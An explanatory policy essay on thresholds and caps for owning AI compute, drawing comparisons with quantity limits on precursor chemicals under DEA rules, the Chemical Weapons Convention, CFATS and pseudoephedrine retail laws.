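# Limits on owning AI compute, and how to keep them working as chips and algorithms improve

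## What is a limit on owning AI compute, and why does it age?

A limit on owning AI compute is a rule that sets how much AI hardware a person, company or public body may hold before an obligation applies. Compute means the hardware that trains and runs AI systems, or the amount of calculation that hardware performs. The obligation may be as light as an entry in a register or as heavy as inspections, a licence or surrender of the hardware. Such proposals come mostly from people who want governments to be able to slow or halt AI development, which they think may one day be necessary. Each proposal includes a number that goes out of date as better algorithms get more out of the same hardware and better chips put more computing power into each unit.

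### Chips, operations and speed

An AI chip is a processor designed to do enormous amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. The best-known families are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives a sense of scale. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 on release in 2022. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, roughly as much as a microwave oven. A project to build one of the most capable models needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. One company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the leading chips, mostly in Taiwan.

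FLOP and FLOP/s are easily confused. FLOP is the total number of arithmetic operations performed, while FLOP/s is the number a machine performs each second. A law-review article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. A slow machine can perform as many operations as a fast one if it runs for long enough. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision (sixteen binary digits for each number). In a day at full rated speed it performs about 8.6 × 10^19 operations, and ten H100s reach the same total in under two and a half hours. A limit on hardware therefore limits how fast someone can compute, but it limits their total computation only if they are short of time.

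The H100 is also the unit for measuring other chips. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. Epoch AI converts at 8-bit precision, not 16-bit. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, this choice makes little difference in most cases, since halving the precision usually doubles the speed of any chip. A larger weakness is that the unit is based on manufacturers' specifications, which can differ from performance in real use.

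Training a model and running it make very different demands on this hardware. In training, the developer passes huge quantities of data through a network and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Running the finished model, called inference, means giving it an input and computing an answer. Barnett (2026) observes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Serving millions of users takes many more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for serving its products. Much the same chips can do both jobs, so a count of chips does not reveal whether the owner plans to train models or run them.

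### Why count hardware at all?

Even when the worry is about what models can do, regulators have a reason to limit hardware, because a developer finds out what a model can do only after training it. More training compute lowers a model's error rate fairly smoothly, but particular abilities arrive less predictably. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Small versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.

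Some researchers dispute that such jumps are real. They argue that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a measure giving credit for nearly correct answers would show steady improvement. The article replies that all-or-nothing results are often what matter, as with a self-driving car that either crashes or does not. Even if improvement were steady, a regulator would still have to guess which level of performance was dangerous.

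A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, and an inspector can count chips before anyone switches them on. Barnett argues that waiting until after training is risky because a trained model is a file. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to a rival.

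Compute is therefore a usable but imprecise proxy for danger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends treating a training limit as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. An ownership limit is an even less direct measure of danger, since it is based on what someone could train rather than what anyone has trained. Google and Meta both use a significant amount of their AI compute to recommend content and place advertisements, and a simple count of chips would treat that hardware like any other.

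### Four limits that people confuse

A training threshold limits the total FLOP that go into one model, whoever owns the hardware. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, above which a developer takes on extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set another, but President Trump revoked the order. California's legislature passed a third, which the governor vetoed.

Export limits apply when a chip, or the technology to make it, crosses a border. Since January 2026 the United States has considered case by case whether to license sales to China of chips that perform no better than Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. The rule does not limit an American company that buys the same chips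 for use in the United States.

A limit on unregistered clusters applies to chips that work together in one place. If a cluster exceeds a certain size, its owner must declare it or accept monitoring. Biden's order also required reports on very large clusters. A limit on total ownership counts all the chips one owner has, wherever they are. A company with ten chips at each of a thousand sites could stay under most cluster limits and still exceed a limit on total ownership.

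Suppose a cloud company owns 200,000 H100s, half in Ohio and half in Texas, and rents the Ohio half to an AI developer for three months. A training threshold applies to the developer if the run is large enough. An export limit does not apply, because no chip has left the country. A cluster rule requires the cloud company to register both sites. A limit on total ownership counts all 200,000 chips against the cloud company and none against the developer, even though the developer did the training.

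Cluster limits and total limits are both possession thresholds, meaning amounts of hardware above which an owner must register, accept monitoring, obtain a licence or give up the hardware. A cap is a strict threshold above which the law forbids ownership or allows it only in monitored facilities.

### Low thresholds and high caps

The level of the limit determines who the rule applies to. At the low end is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to prohibit building superhuman AI. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and is roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has. At the high end, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites 10^20 FLOP/s as a figure that regulatory proposals often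 use for the capacity of a cluster. That is about 100,000 H100s, more than 6,000 times MIRI's limit.

A low threshold is meant to bring every sizeable cluster to regulators' attention. A large cloud company passes it almost at once, registers, and may then keep buying chips, so the rule mainly affects small owners who would rather not register. MIRI's draft is technically a cap, since it allows larger clusters only in monitored facilities, but inside those facilities it mainly restricts how the chips are used.

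A high cap, by contrast, restrains only the few companies or states that could train the largest models. Everyone below the cap can carry on unnoticed, which is tolerable as long as none of them can do serious harm, but that assumption gets weaker with time. A government could adopt both limits, using a low threshold to find the hardware and a high cap to restrain the biggest holders. An argument against one often doesn't apply to the other.

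### How a fixed number ages

One reason a limit ages is that algorithms become more efficient, so a given amount of compute yields more capability. Sixteen H100s running at full rated speed would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and real clusters run slower than that. If someone publishes a method that produces an equally capable model with a quarter of the compute, the same chips would need only six months. The unchanged law would then permit training that was barely practical before. In the extreme case, Barnett argues, if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, control through hardware would probably become infeasible.

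Chip progress weakens a limit in a different way. A limit of 100 chips would let an owner of TPUv7s have 2.3 times the computing speed of an owner of H100s. Writing the limit in H100-equivalents fixes this, but the permitted amount still gets physically smaller and cheaper as chips improve. Sixteen H100-equivalents fit into about seven TPUv7s, which are easier to house and hide. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2016, so computing speed that cost $17,000 in 2016 cost about $1,000 six years later. Individuals become able to afford an amount of computing that once only institutions could.

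Another problem with high caps is that more businesses reach them as the industry grows. In September 2024 the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. A cap at that level would have constrained one or two sites at most. By late November 2026 each of the five largest sites had more than seven times as much. A fixed cap can therefore allow more capable AI over time while also constraining more businesses. Owners will press for a higher cap because it constrains more of them, even though the growth in capability is a reason to lower it.

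### Where things stand in late 2026

No government appears to limit ownership of AI compute as such. Al Ramiah and colleagues described the infrastructure behind AI development as "largely unregulated" in September 2025. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026, describes how governments regulate compute through export controls and thresholds on model training, but mentions no cap on how much compute a company may own.

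Ownership is nonetheless very concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's compute. For the location of chips rather than their ownership, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

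The largest buildings are easy to name. Epoch AI now tracks 99 AI data centres, mostly with the help of satellite images and permits.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 |

Barnett finds this reassuring and writes that the vast majority of AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, but the public record supports a weaker claim. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch AI's finding that the sixty-odd very large sites in operation or under construction in July 2026 amounted to about 12 million H100-equivalents, some 27% of the compute deployed worldwide. The rest may well be in large data centres too, but outsiders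 have not yet mapped them. A regulator could learn who owns most of the chips by writing to five companies, but would need longer to learn where they all are.

The companies that use AI compute don't always own it. Epoch AI's median estimates are that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both companies own very little of that hardware and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. An ownership cap of one million H100-equivalents would have restricted Google but not OpenAI, unless the law also counted rented compute.

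Governments already face a similar problem with chemical precursors, which have lawful uses but can also be turned into illicit drugs or weapons. Pseudoephedrine, for instance, relieves a blocked nose but is also a precursor of methamphetamine. Governments do not want to ban such chemicals outright, because most buyers are innocent, and the same is true of AI chips. Instead, they let people buy small amounts freely and require records or a licence for larger amounts, or refuse the sale. Traffickers respond by splitting purchases to stay below the threshold, or by switching to a closely related chemical that is not on the list. An owner of AI chips could similarly divide a cluster, or could simply wait for a better chip or training method. Waiting does not help traffickers in the same way, because the amount of precursor needed to make a given quantity of drug does not fall several-fold in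 a year. In other respects, chemical controls provide decades of experience with dual-use goods, limits by quantity and opponents who adapt.

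## How were quantity limits on precursor chemicals set?

Governments limit dual-use chemicals by quantity in several ways. Drug agencies count how much a seller supplies to one customer in a month. Limits under the treaty that bans chemical weapons are mostly based on how much a plant makes in a year. Until 2023, an American security programme based its limits on how much a site held, which makes it the closest precedent for a limit on owning AI chips. It is also the most useful to study, because the officials who wrote it published their reasons for most of the quantities it used.

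### Drug precursors

The 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking put precursors under international control. It lists them in two tables, which began with six entries each. Table I included ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, and Table II included common industrial chemicals such as acetone. The rules for Table I are stricter because an importing country can ask for notice of every shipment before it leaves.

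Neither table gives a quantity, but the convention invites governments to stop manufacturers and distributors from building up more stock than normal business and market conditions require. Because this limit on possession has no number, it can't go out of date the way a number does. But a trader cannot tell in advance how much is too much, and "normal business" expands with the industry. A similar limit would restrain AI companies very little, because their normal business is to buy more chips every year.

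American law adds quantity thresholds for some chemicals. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) keeps two lists of chemicals, which appear in eCFR's *Records and Reports of Listed Chemicals and Certain Machines*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. In July 2026, List I had 42 entries, mostly precursors in the strict sense, and List II had 11, mostly solvents and other processing chemicals. A company that sells a listed chemical must keep a record of the sale for two years and tell the DEA about suspicious orders, such as those with an extraordinary quantity or an odd method of payment. If the chemical has a threshold, these duties begin only when sales reach it. The thresholds vary widely, as a chart the DEA updated in November 2025 shows.

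| Chemical | Threshold for domestic sales | Threshold for imports and exports |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudoephedrine | any quantity | any quantity |
| Ergotamine | 20 g | 20 g |
| Phenylacetic acid | 1 kg | 1 kg |
| Anthranilic acid | 30 kg | 30 kg |
| Potassium permanganate | 55 kg | 500 kg |
| Acetone | 150 kg | 1,500 kg |
| Acetic anhydride | 1,023 kg | 1,023 kg |

The regulations don't explain these figures, but some of the reasons are easy to guess. Ergotamine is a precursor of LSD, which people take in micrograms, so a few grams can make many doses. Acetone is a common workshop solvent, and a threshold in grams would cover even nail salons. The import and export threshold for acetone is ten times the domestic one, probably because importers and exporters ship in bulk.

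American rules apply the threshold to a customer's total purchases in a calendar month, to counter the splitting of purchases, known as structuring. If the threshold is one kilogram and a customer buys 400 grams three times in June, the third purchase brings the total to 1.2 kilograms, and the seller must treat that sale as regulated. eCFR's *Maintenance of records* also requires a seller with several branches to have a system for spotting customers who buy a little at each.

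According to the DEA's *Guidance on Reporting Cumulative Threshold Transactions*, an exporter adds up its shipments of one chemical to each foreign customer, so a customer with three exporters has three separate totals. An importer must add up all its imports of the chemical, whoever supplied them. The import rule is harder to evade because the company receiving the chemical can't lower its total by splitting orders among suppliers.

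For domestic sales, each seller keeps its own monthly total, which resets on the first of each month. The rule does not require unconnected sellers to pool their figures. For three very common solvents, including acetone, domestic sellers do not have to keep a monthly total. These gaps may be tolerable for chemicals, which lawful buyers use up. AI chips last for years, so someone could assemble a large cluster from modest monthly orders. A limit on owning chips would therefore need a running total for each owner.

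Twenty-two of the 42 List I entries have no threshold, so sellers must record every sale, however small. These include ephedrine, pseudoephedrine, iodine, red phosphorus and several fentanyl precursors, although medicines that contain some of these chemicals follow separate retail rules. Propionic anhydride has a threshold of one gram, which has nearly the same effect. Fentanyl is so potent that a small parcel of precursor can supply a great many doses, so any threshold high enough to spare laboratories the paperwork would also let traffickers buy useful amounts without a record. A limit on AI chips would likewise give way to a record of every sale if algorithms improved until a handful of chips could do serious harm.

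### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains weapons agents and their immediate precursors, which have hardly any peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some industrial uses. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk, though armies once used a few, such as phosgene, as weapons. Companies declare their activities to their own government, which reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW sends inspectors.

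The thresholds are higher for less dangerous chemicals. A laboratory may make just under 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine without declaring it. Schedule 2 chemicals must be declared from one kilogram, 100 kilograms or one tonne a year, depending on the chemical, and inspections start at ten times those amounts. *Activities Involving Schedule 3 Chemicals*, from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the American rule for Schedule 3. A site must declare if one of its plants makes more than 30 tonnes of a chemical in a year, and is subject to routine inspection above 200 tonnes. The wide gap between the declaration and inspection thresholds lets a small inspectorate know about many sites while visiting only the larger ones.

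The treaty also limits each country to a total of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time, across all permitted purposes. International caps on possession are rare. Almost nobody has a lawful reason to want more than this one allows, which is an advantage that a cap on AI chips would lack.

Two details of the American rules address problems that a limit on hardware would also face. Companies must declare what they expect to make next year as well as what they made last year, and must report a planned increase at least 15 days ahead. Selling a plant partway through the year also does not reset the count. The old and new owners may file separately, but both must report even if neither passes the threshold alone, and BIS adds their figures together. However, the count for a site leaves out any plant that made 30 tonnes or less, so several small plants side by side can go undeclared.

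A limit by weight also needs a rule for mixtures, or a company could dilute a listed chemical and claim to have none. The treaty exempts mixtures below a certain concentration, on the view that a weak mixture is little use to a weapon-maker if the chemical is hard to recover. For Schedule 3 the American cut-off is 80%. For the three most toxic chemicals in Schedule 2, known as Schedule 2A, it was 30% until July 2023, when BIS lowered it to 10%. A tonne of waste that is one-fifth PFIB, a toxic by-product of making certain fluorine compounds, contains 200 kilograms of PFIB, twice the amount that requires a declaration. None of that PFIB counted towards the limit until the 2023 change.

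BIS explained the change in the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*. In 2009 the treaty's members had agreed on stricter guidelines, which exempt mixtures containing 1% or less of the chemical, and exempt mixtures between 1% and 10% only if the annual amount of the chemical stays below the inspection threshold. The United States acted more than thirteen years later and could adopt the guidelines only in part, because a 1998 law forbids routine reporting requirements for Schedule 2 mixtures below 10%. Congress had set that figure before the treaty's members agreed on theirs, and BIS has had to work around it since. BIS expected the change to produce few if any new reports.

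### Chemical plants and the threshold for possession

In October 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate security at chemical sites that terrorists might attack or steal from. The department issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). The department's *Appendix to Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) lists several hundred chemicals, each with a "screening threshold quantity". Anyone who possessed at least that much had 60 days to fill in an online questionnaire.

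Once a site passed the threshold, the department used its answers to the questionnaire and further assessment to decide whether it was high-risk. Only high-risk sites had to write security plans and admit inspectors. By 2023, the programme rated about 3,200 sites as high-risk out of some 45,000 that handled hazardous chemicals, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit office. Because the first stage required little more than a form from owners, officials could set the quantities fairly low. They could also write to a site below the threshold, or with a chemical not on the list, and require it to fill in the questionnaire, which a numerical limit alone would not allow.

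The department based some of the thresholds on estimates of harm. For Schedule 1 chemicals it set a combined threshold of 100 grams, on the advice of its analysis centre. For most explosives and their precursors it set 400 pounds (about 180 kilograms), from an estimate of what a small vehicle bomb would require. Companies had asked the department to use the Chemical Weapons Convention's quantities for Schedule 2 chemicals. It refused, on the grounds that the treaty's figures are meant to stop governments from building arsenals and are far too high to stop terrorists. It chose 2.2 pounds (one kilogram) for Schedule 2 chemicals, and 220 pounds for the Schedule 3 chemicals that it listed. The treaty requires a declaration for Schedule 3 chemicals only above 30 tonnes, 300 times as much. The comparison is rough, because the treaty's figure is for a year's production and the CFATS figure was for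 stock on site, but most of the difference arises because the treaty is aimed at governments and CFATS was aimed at terrorists. Anyone who sets a limit on AI chips also has to choose between guarding against a rival state and a small group.

Other numbers came from rules for preventing industrial accidents. EPA (1994), the federal environmental regulator, had set thresholds of 500 to 20,000 pounds for toxic substances and 10,000 pounds for flammable ones. The Department of Homeland Security first proposed using 75% of these figures, because a deliberate attack could be worse than an accident. After industry objected, the department adopted the full figures and relied on a stricter method of counting. EPA counts the amount in a single process, since an accident usually empties one vessel, while CFATS counted everything on the site. A plant with three separate tanks of 4,000 pounds each would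 be under a 10,000-pound limit by EPA's method and over it by CFATS's.

In April 2007 the department proposed a harm-based threshold of 7,500 pounds for propane. Almost 4,000 of the roughly 4,300 comments on its list were about propane. Farmers said they heated chicken houses with it, and campsites, bakeries and forklift operators also wrote in. In November the department raised the threshold to 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes), eight times the proposal. This was its estimate of the most that customers such as restaurants and farms typically use. It also told owners to leave out any tank holding 10,000 pounds or less when counting their propane.

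Even the higher figure affected how people behaved. The National Propane Gas Association complained in its *DHS CFATS Reauthorization Issue Brief* (2023) that the threshold "creates artificial ceilings for propane storage". The association was lobbying against the rule, but the complaint is plausible because owners can avoid paperwork by staying just below the threshold. The result was smaller propane reserves in cold weather, and a limit on AI chips would likely lead many owners to build clusters slightly smaller than the limit.

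Chlorine got a special threshold for a different reason, mostly to keep the number of holders within what the department thought it could supervise. For theft, the department's general threshold for gases of chlorine's toxicity was 45 pounds, or three standard packages, which it considered enough to cause serious harm. It set chlorine's at 500 pounds. American plants were making 11 million tonnes of chlorine a year and shipping about four million of it around the country. The department wrote that the lower threshold would be "difficult for DHS to effectively implement, manage, and enforce" and would burden manufacturers. It also said smaller amounts were unlikely to have significant consequences, which is hard to reconcile with its 45-pound threshold for similarly toxic gases.

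The department also raised the threshold for ammonium nitrate fertiliser, from 400 pounds under the general rule to 2,000, to exclude individual farmers. It argued in part that terrorists are less interested in attacking thinly populated areas. But the threshold was meant to address theft, and this argument is a poor reason to ignore theft from farms, even if it is a fair reason not to worry about attacks on them.

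The first draft of the list had also applied to "any amount" of 105 chemicals. Commenters noted that one of the 105, phosphorus, is in a glass of milk, and predicted that hundreds of thousands of homes, schools and dental surgeries would have to file. The department, which had planned for 40,000 questionnaires, replaced every "any amount" entry. The DEA can manage a threshold of zero because its duties fall on the relatively few companies that trade in the chemicals, whereas a zero threshold for possession applies to everyone who has any amount of them. If a limit on AI chips had to drop close to zero, regulators would probably do better to put the duty on makers and sellers than on owners.

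The department sometimes controlled only the ingredients that were easiest to watch. It dropped acetone and urea, which are cheap and widely sold, because it was already controlling less common chemicals that a bomb-maker would also need. This reasoning came from a National Research Council report, which had concluded that controlling every precursor of explosives was not feasible.

The department was less strict about how a site's boundaries were drawn. Universities objected that their chemicals were spread in tiny amounts across hundreds of laboratories. The department refused to exempt them but allowed them, where appropriate, to report building by building instead of for the whole campus. It kept the power to redraw the boundaries itself, since otherwise an owner could have got below a threshold by redrawing them.

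### How CFATS ended

The programme depended on a law that Congress had to renew, and that law expired on 28 July 2023. According to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023), the House had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage before the Senate left for the summer. Even the chemical industry was worried about the lapse.

The limit ended because the programme expired, and more than three years later it has not returned. GAO describes it as discontinued. The agency that ran it can no longer inspect sites, order improvements or require sites to report their chemicals. It also can no longer check workers against the government's terrorist watchlist. It had checked about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the list. A voluntary scheme continues, but the agency's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. Nobody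 has measured how the lapse affected security. GAO wanted to examine the programme's old records but found that the agency no longer kept them in a usable form.

### What the numbers rest on

CFATS shows that a regulator can set a threshold by the amount that does harm, the amount that ordinary users need, or the amount that inspectors can handle. These criteria often conflict. The department wrote special rules for propane, chlorine and ammonium nitrate, and each rule set a higher threshold than the general rule would have. All three chemicals were too widespread for the stricter threshold to be practical. AI chips are becoming more widespread too, so a regulator should expect the same pressure to raise the limit.

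The 60,000-pound figure for propane at least did not become outdated, whereas a limit on AI chips would. In the table, "probably" means that officials gave no reason and the one listed is inferred.

| Rule | Quantity | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| US drug controls, fentanyl precursors | mostly any quantity | harm, probably |
| US drug controls, domestic sales of acetone | 150 kg | ordinary use, probably |
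| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 3 declarations | 30 tonnes a year | harm that a state could do |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 3 inspections | 200 tonnes a year | inspectors' capacity, probably |
| US rule for Schedule 2A mixtures | 10% concentration | harm, limited by a 1998 statute |
| CFATS, Schedule 1 chemicals | 100 g in total | harm that a terrorist could do |
| CFATS, most explosives and their precursors | 400 lb | harm that a terrorist could do |
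| CFATS, propane | 60,000 lb | ordinary use |
| CFATS, ammonium nitrate fertiliser | 2,000 lb | ordinary use |
| CFATS, theft of chlorine | 500 lb | inspectors' capacity and the burden on industry |

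## What did the exemption for medicines do to the limits?

Most people who buy pseudoephedrine buy it as cold tablets, so they never encounter the DEA's threshold of zero. Medicines have separate retail rules, which came from five federal laws passed between 1988 and 2005. The first law exempted finished medicines entirely, and the later ones narrowed the exemption as traffickers learned to use it. A limit on AI hardware could face the same problem, because ordinary people also buy some of that hardware, such as graphics cards for gaming computers.

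### How the exemption shrank

The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988 made companies keep records of bulk ephedrine and pseudoephedrine and give notice of imports and exports. It did not apply to tablets or capsules. Shops had been allowed to sell pseudoephedrine without a prescription since 1976, according to Pharmacy Times' *Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 Takes Aim at Drug Crisis* (2022), so tablets were easy to get.

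Traffickers switched from powder to tablets. In 1993 Congress ended the exemption for tablets in which ephedrine was the only active ingredient. The new law also required distributors to register with the DEA and let the agency cancel a registration without proving criminal intent (Franco 2007, *Methamphetamine*). Tablets containing pseudoephedrine remained exempt, so traffickers turned to those.

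A 1996 law extended the rules to pseudoephedrine tablets, but only for sales above 24 grams. It also exempted blister packs, whose tablets have to be pressed out one at a time, presumably because Congress thought nobody would open thousands of packs by hand. In 2000 Congress lowered the threshold to 9 grams a sale and limited packages to 3 grams, but kept the exemption for blister packs. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) write in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that each federal law led producers to switch to sources that were still unregulated. Buyers could also stay under the threshold by splitting their purchases among several shops. By 2004 many small American laboratories depended on ordinary cold medicine.

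States acted before Congress did. Oklahoma put pseudoephedrine behind the counter in 2004, and 35 states had passed retail limits by 2006. The federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which took effect during 2006, limited each buyer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month, including blister packs. Shops had to lock the tablets away or keep them behind the counter, check each buyer's identity and record the sale in a logbook. Nine grams is more than a month's treatment at the usual maximum dose, so the monthly limit seems to be based on ordinary use, like the CFATS threshold for propane. Nearly all patients had to sign the logbook, though few would reach the limit.

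### Two suppliers closed in 1995

The closure of two companies affected the drug market more than any of the retail limits did. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that together provided more than half of the precursors used nationally to make methamphetamine. One supplier's distribution network was responsible for 830 million tablets. According to Franco, the DEA could not have closed the suppliers without the 1993 law.

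Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened next.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | tripled | complete within 4 months |
| Purity | fell from 90% to 20% | nearly complete within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | fell 50% | nearly complete within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | fell 35% | nearly complete within 18 months |
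| Felony methamphetamine arrests | fell 50% | nearly complete within 18 months |

Purity recovered much more slowly than price, so for about a year buyers probably paid the old price for a weaker drug. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime.

They attributed the success to a "highly concentrated input supply market" (quoted in the blog post *It's hard to change a market*) and warned that it might be difficult to repeat with cocaine or heroin. The supply of leading AI chips is even more concentrated, since TSMC makes nearly all of them. Traffickers needed only months to find new sources of a common medicine, whereas a chip buyer cut off from TSMC would probably wait years for an equal supplier. However, cutting off supply would not remove the chips that people already own.

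Other research also suggests that precursor controls had real but temporary effects. James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu, whose study Franco summarises, followed hospital admissions in California through the federal rules that took effect in 1989, 1995 and 1997. Methamphetamine admissions had risen for seven years before the 1989 rules on bulk chemicals. They then fell for about two years, and rose again until August 1995, a month after the rules on ephedrine tablets took effect. Government data show that prices rose sharply after all three sets of rules. Giommoni's *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* reviews twelve studies by Cunningham's team, which link precursor controls to lower purity and fewer hospital admissions. In before-and-after comparisons like these, other changes can look like the effect of a law. That is less of a worry for 1995, when the changes were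 so large and abrupt, but the study of that year can't separate the effects of the new law from those of the DEA's raids.

### Retail limits and split purchases

Retail limits are easier to evaluate because states adopted them at different times. Dobkin and colleagues compared states month by month from January 2002 to March 2008, allowing for national trends and each state's own trend. These adjustments matter because police were already finding fewer laboratories before most of the laws took effect. They estimate that the limits reduced the number of laboratories discovered by 36%, from about 14 a month in an average state to about nine. Production capacity within a state fell by about a quarter.

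Methamphetamine users seem to have been barely affected. The study found no rise in the drug's price, no fall in its purity, and no clear change in drug arrests or in positive tests among hospital patients. The data on workplace drug tests were precise enough to rule out a change of more than about 10%.

The laboratory figures count only the sites that police found. Since some officers used the new logbooks to find laboratories, the true fall may have been larger than 36%. Several national pharmacy chains planned to restrict sales everywhere in the summer of 2005, which could have hidden some of the effect of later state laws. An analysis of only the 22 states that had acted earlier gave similar results.

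Nationally, the fall in laboratories did not last. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) shows that police reported more than 24,000 laboratory incidents in 2004, a count that includes dump sites and abandoned equipment. The number fell to about 7,000 in 2007 and then climbed above 15,000 in 2010. Officials attributed the rebound to a simpler way of making very small batches and to structuring, which police call smurfing. In smurfing, an organiser recruits many people, who each buy the legal maximum and hand it over.

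Small batches made the limit less effective because one person could lawfully buy enough medicine to make one. This is the closest parallel in the methamphetamine case to an improvement in algorithms. The parallel is imperfect because the new method also produced less of the drug, whereas a better algorithm gets more from the same chips.

Structuring was profitable because a box of tablets that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100. Organisers recruited students, homeless people and pensioners to buy the tablets. Paper logbooks did little to stop this, since each shop saw only its own sales. Some states therefore introduced electronic systems that linked the records and blocked any sale above the limit. In the first seven months of 2012, the largest of these systems blocked about 500,000 purchases in 17 states and allowed 18.7 million.

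Blocking sales did not lead to fewer laboratories. Kentucky began electronic tracking in June 2008, and its laboratory incidents rose from 442 that year to 1,758 in 2011. In Tennessee, a ring of at least eight people used more than 70 false identities to buy over 664 grams in nine months, and the system stopped only one of the purchases. Likewise, a running total of each owner's AI chips would be useful only if regulators knew who the owners were. An owner could stay below the limit by registering several companies, without forging anything.

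Blocking sales also deprived the police of leads. Officers in Indiana and Tennessee told GAO that their older systems had let illegal purchases go through and reported them to police, which gave them a suspect and grounds for a search warrant. Under the new system, the same people stayed within the limit and looked like ordinary customers. A chip regulator would likewise have to choose between refusing a suspicious sale and letting it proceed to see where the chips go.

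### Prescriptions in Oregon and Mississippi

Oregon went further in July 2006 and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine, and Mississippi did the same in July 2010. This almost ended the special treatment of cold medicine, although neither state limited how much a doctor could prescribe.

The best evidence comes from Mississippi, which made medicines containing methamphetamine precursors prescription-only. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015) compared the state with a "synthetic" Mississippi, a weighted average of other places, mainly Tennessee, the District of Columbia, Missouri and Kentucky, chosen to match Mississippi before the law. In the two years after the law, police seized 766 small methamphetamine laboratories in Mississippi, 77% fewer than the 3,403 in the synthetic version. The researchers then ran the same calculation for every other state except Oregon, as if each had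 passed the law, and none showed as large an effect. They found no effect on the price of methamphetamine.

The effect of Oregon's prescription rule is harder to judge. Laboratory incidents there had already fallen by nearly 63% between 2004 and 2005, before the rule. GAO's statistical model associates the rule with a further fall of more than 90%, but James Cunningham's team had found in *Changing over-the-counter ephedrine and pseudoephedrine products to prescription only* that Oregon had too few laboratories left for a large further drop. Reason's *How About Fighting Meth Use by Not Requiring a Prescription for Pseudoephedrine?* reports that a study for the Cascade Policy Institute, an Oregon think tank, also concluded that the rule did not work. GAO's estimate looks too high, because incidents fell by 76% in neighbouring California and by 94% in Washington between 2005 and 2011 without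 such a rule.

Buyers could also cross a state line. Electronic records from Mississippi's neighbours show more than 172,000 purchases by people with Mississippi identity documents. Some of those buyers surely had colds, but local police believed much of the medicine went to laboratories. Arkansas and Alabama responded with laws that stopped most Mississippi residents from buying the tablets there without a prescription.

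NASCSA, an association of state drug-control authorities, counted more than 100 prescription bills in 27 states after 2010, but none led a third state to join Oregon and Mississippi in requiring prescriptions. Those two states dropped the requirement at the start of 2022.

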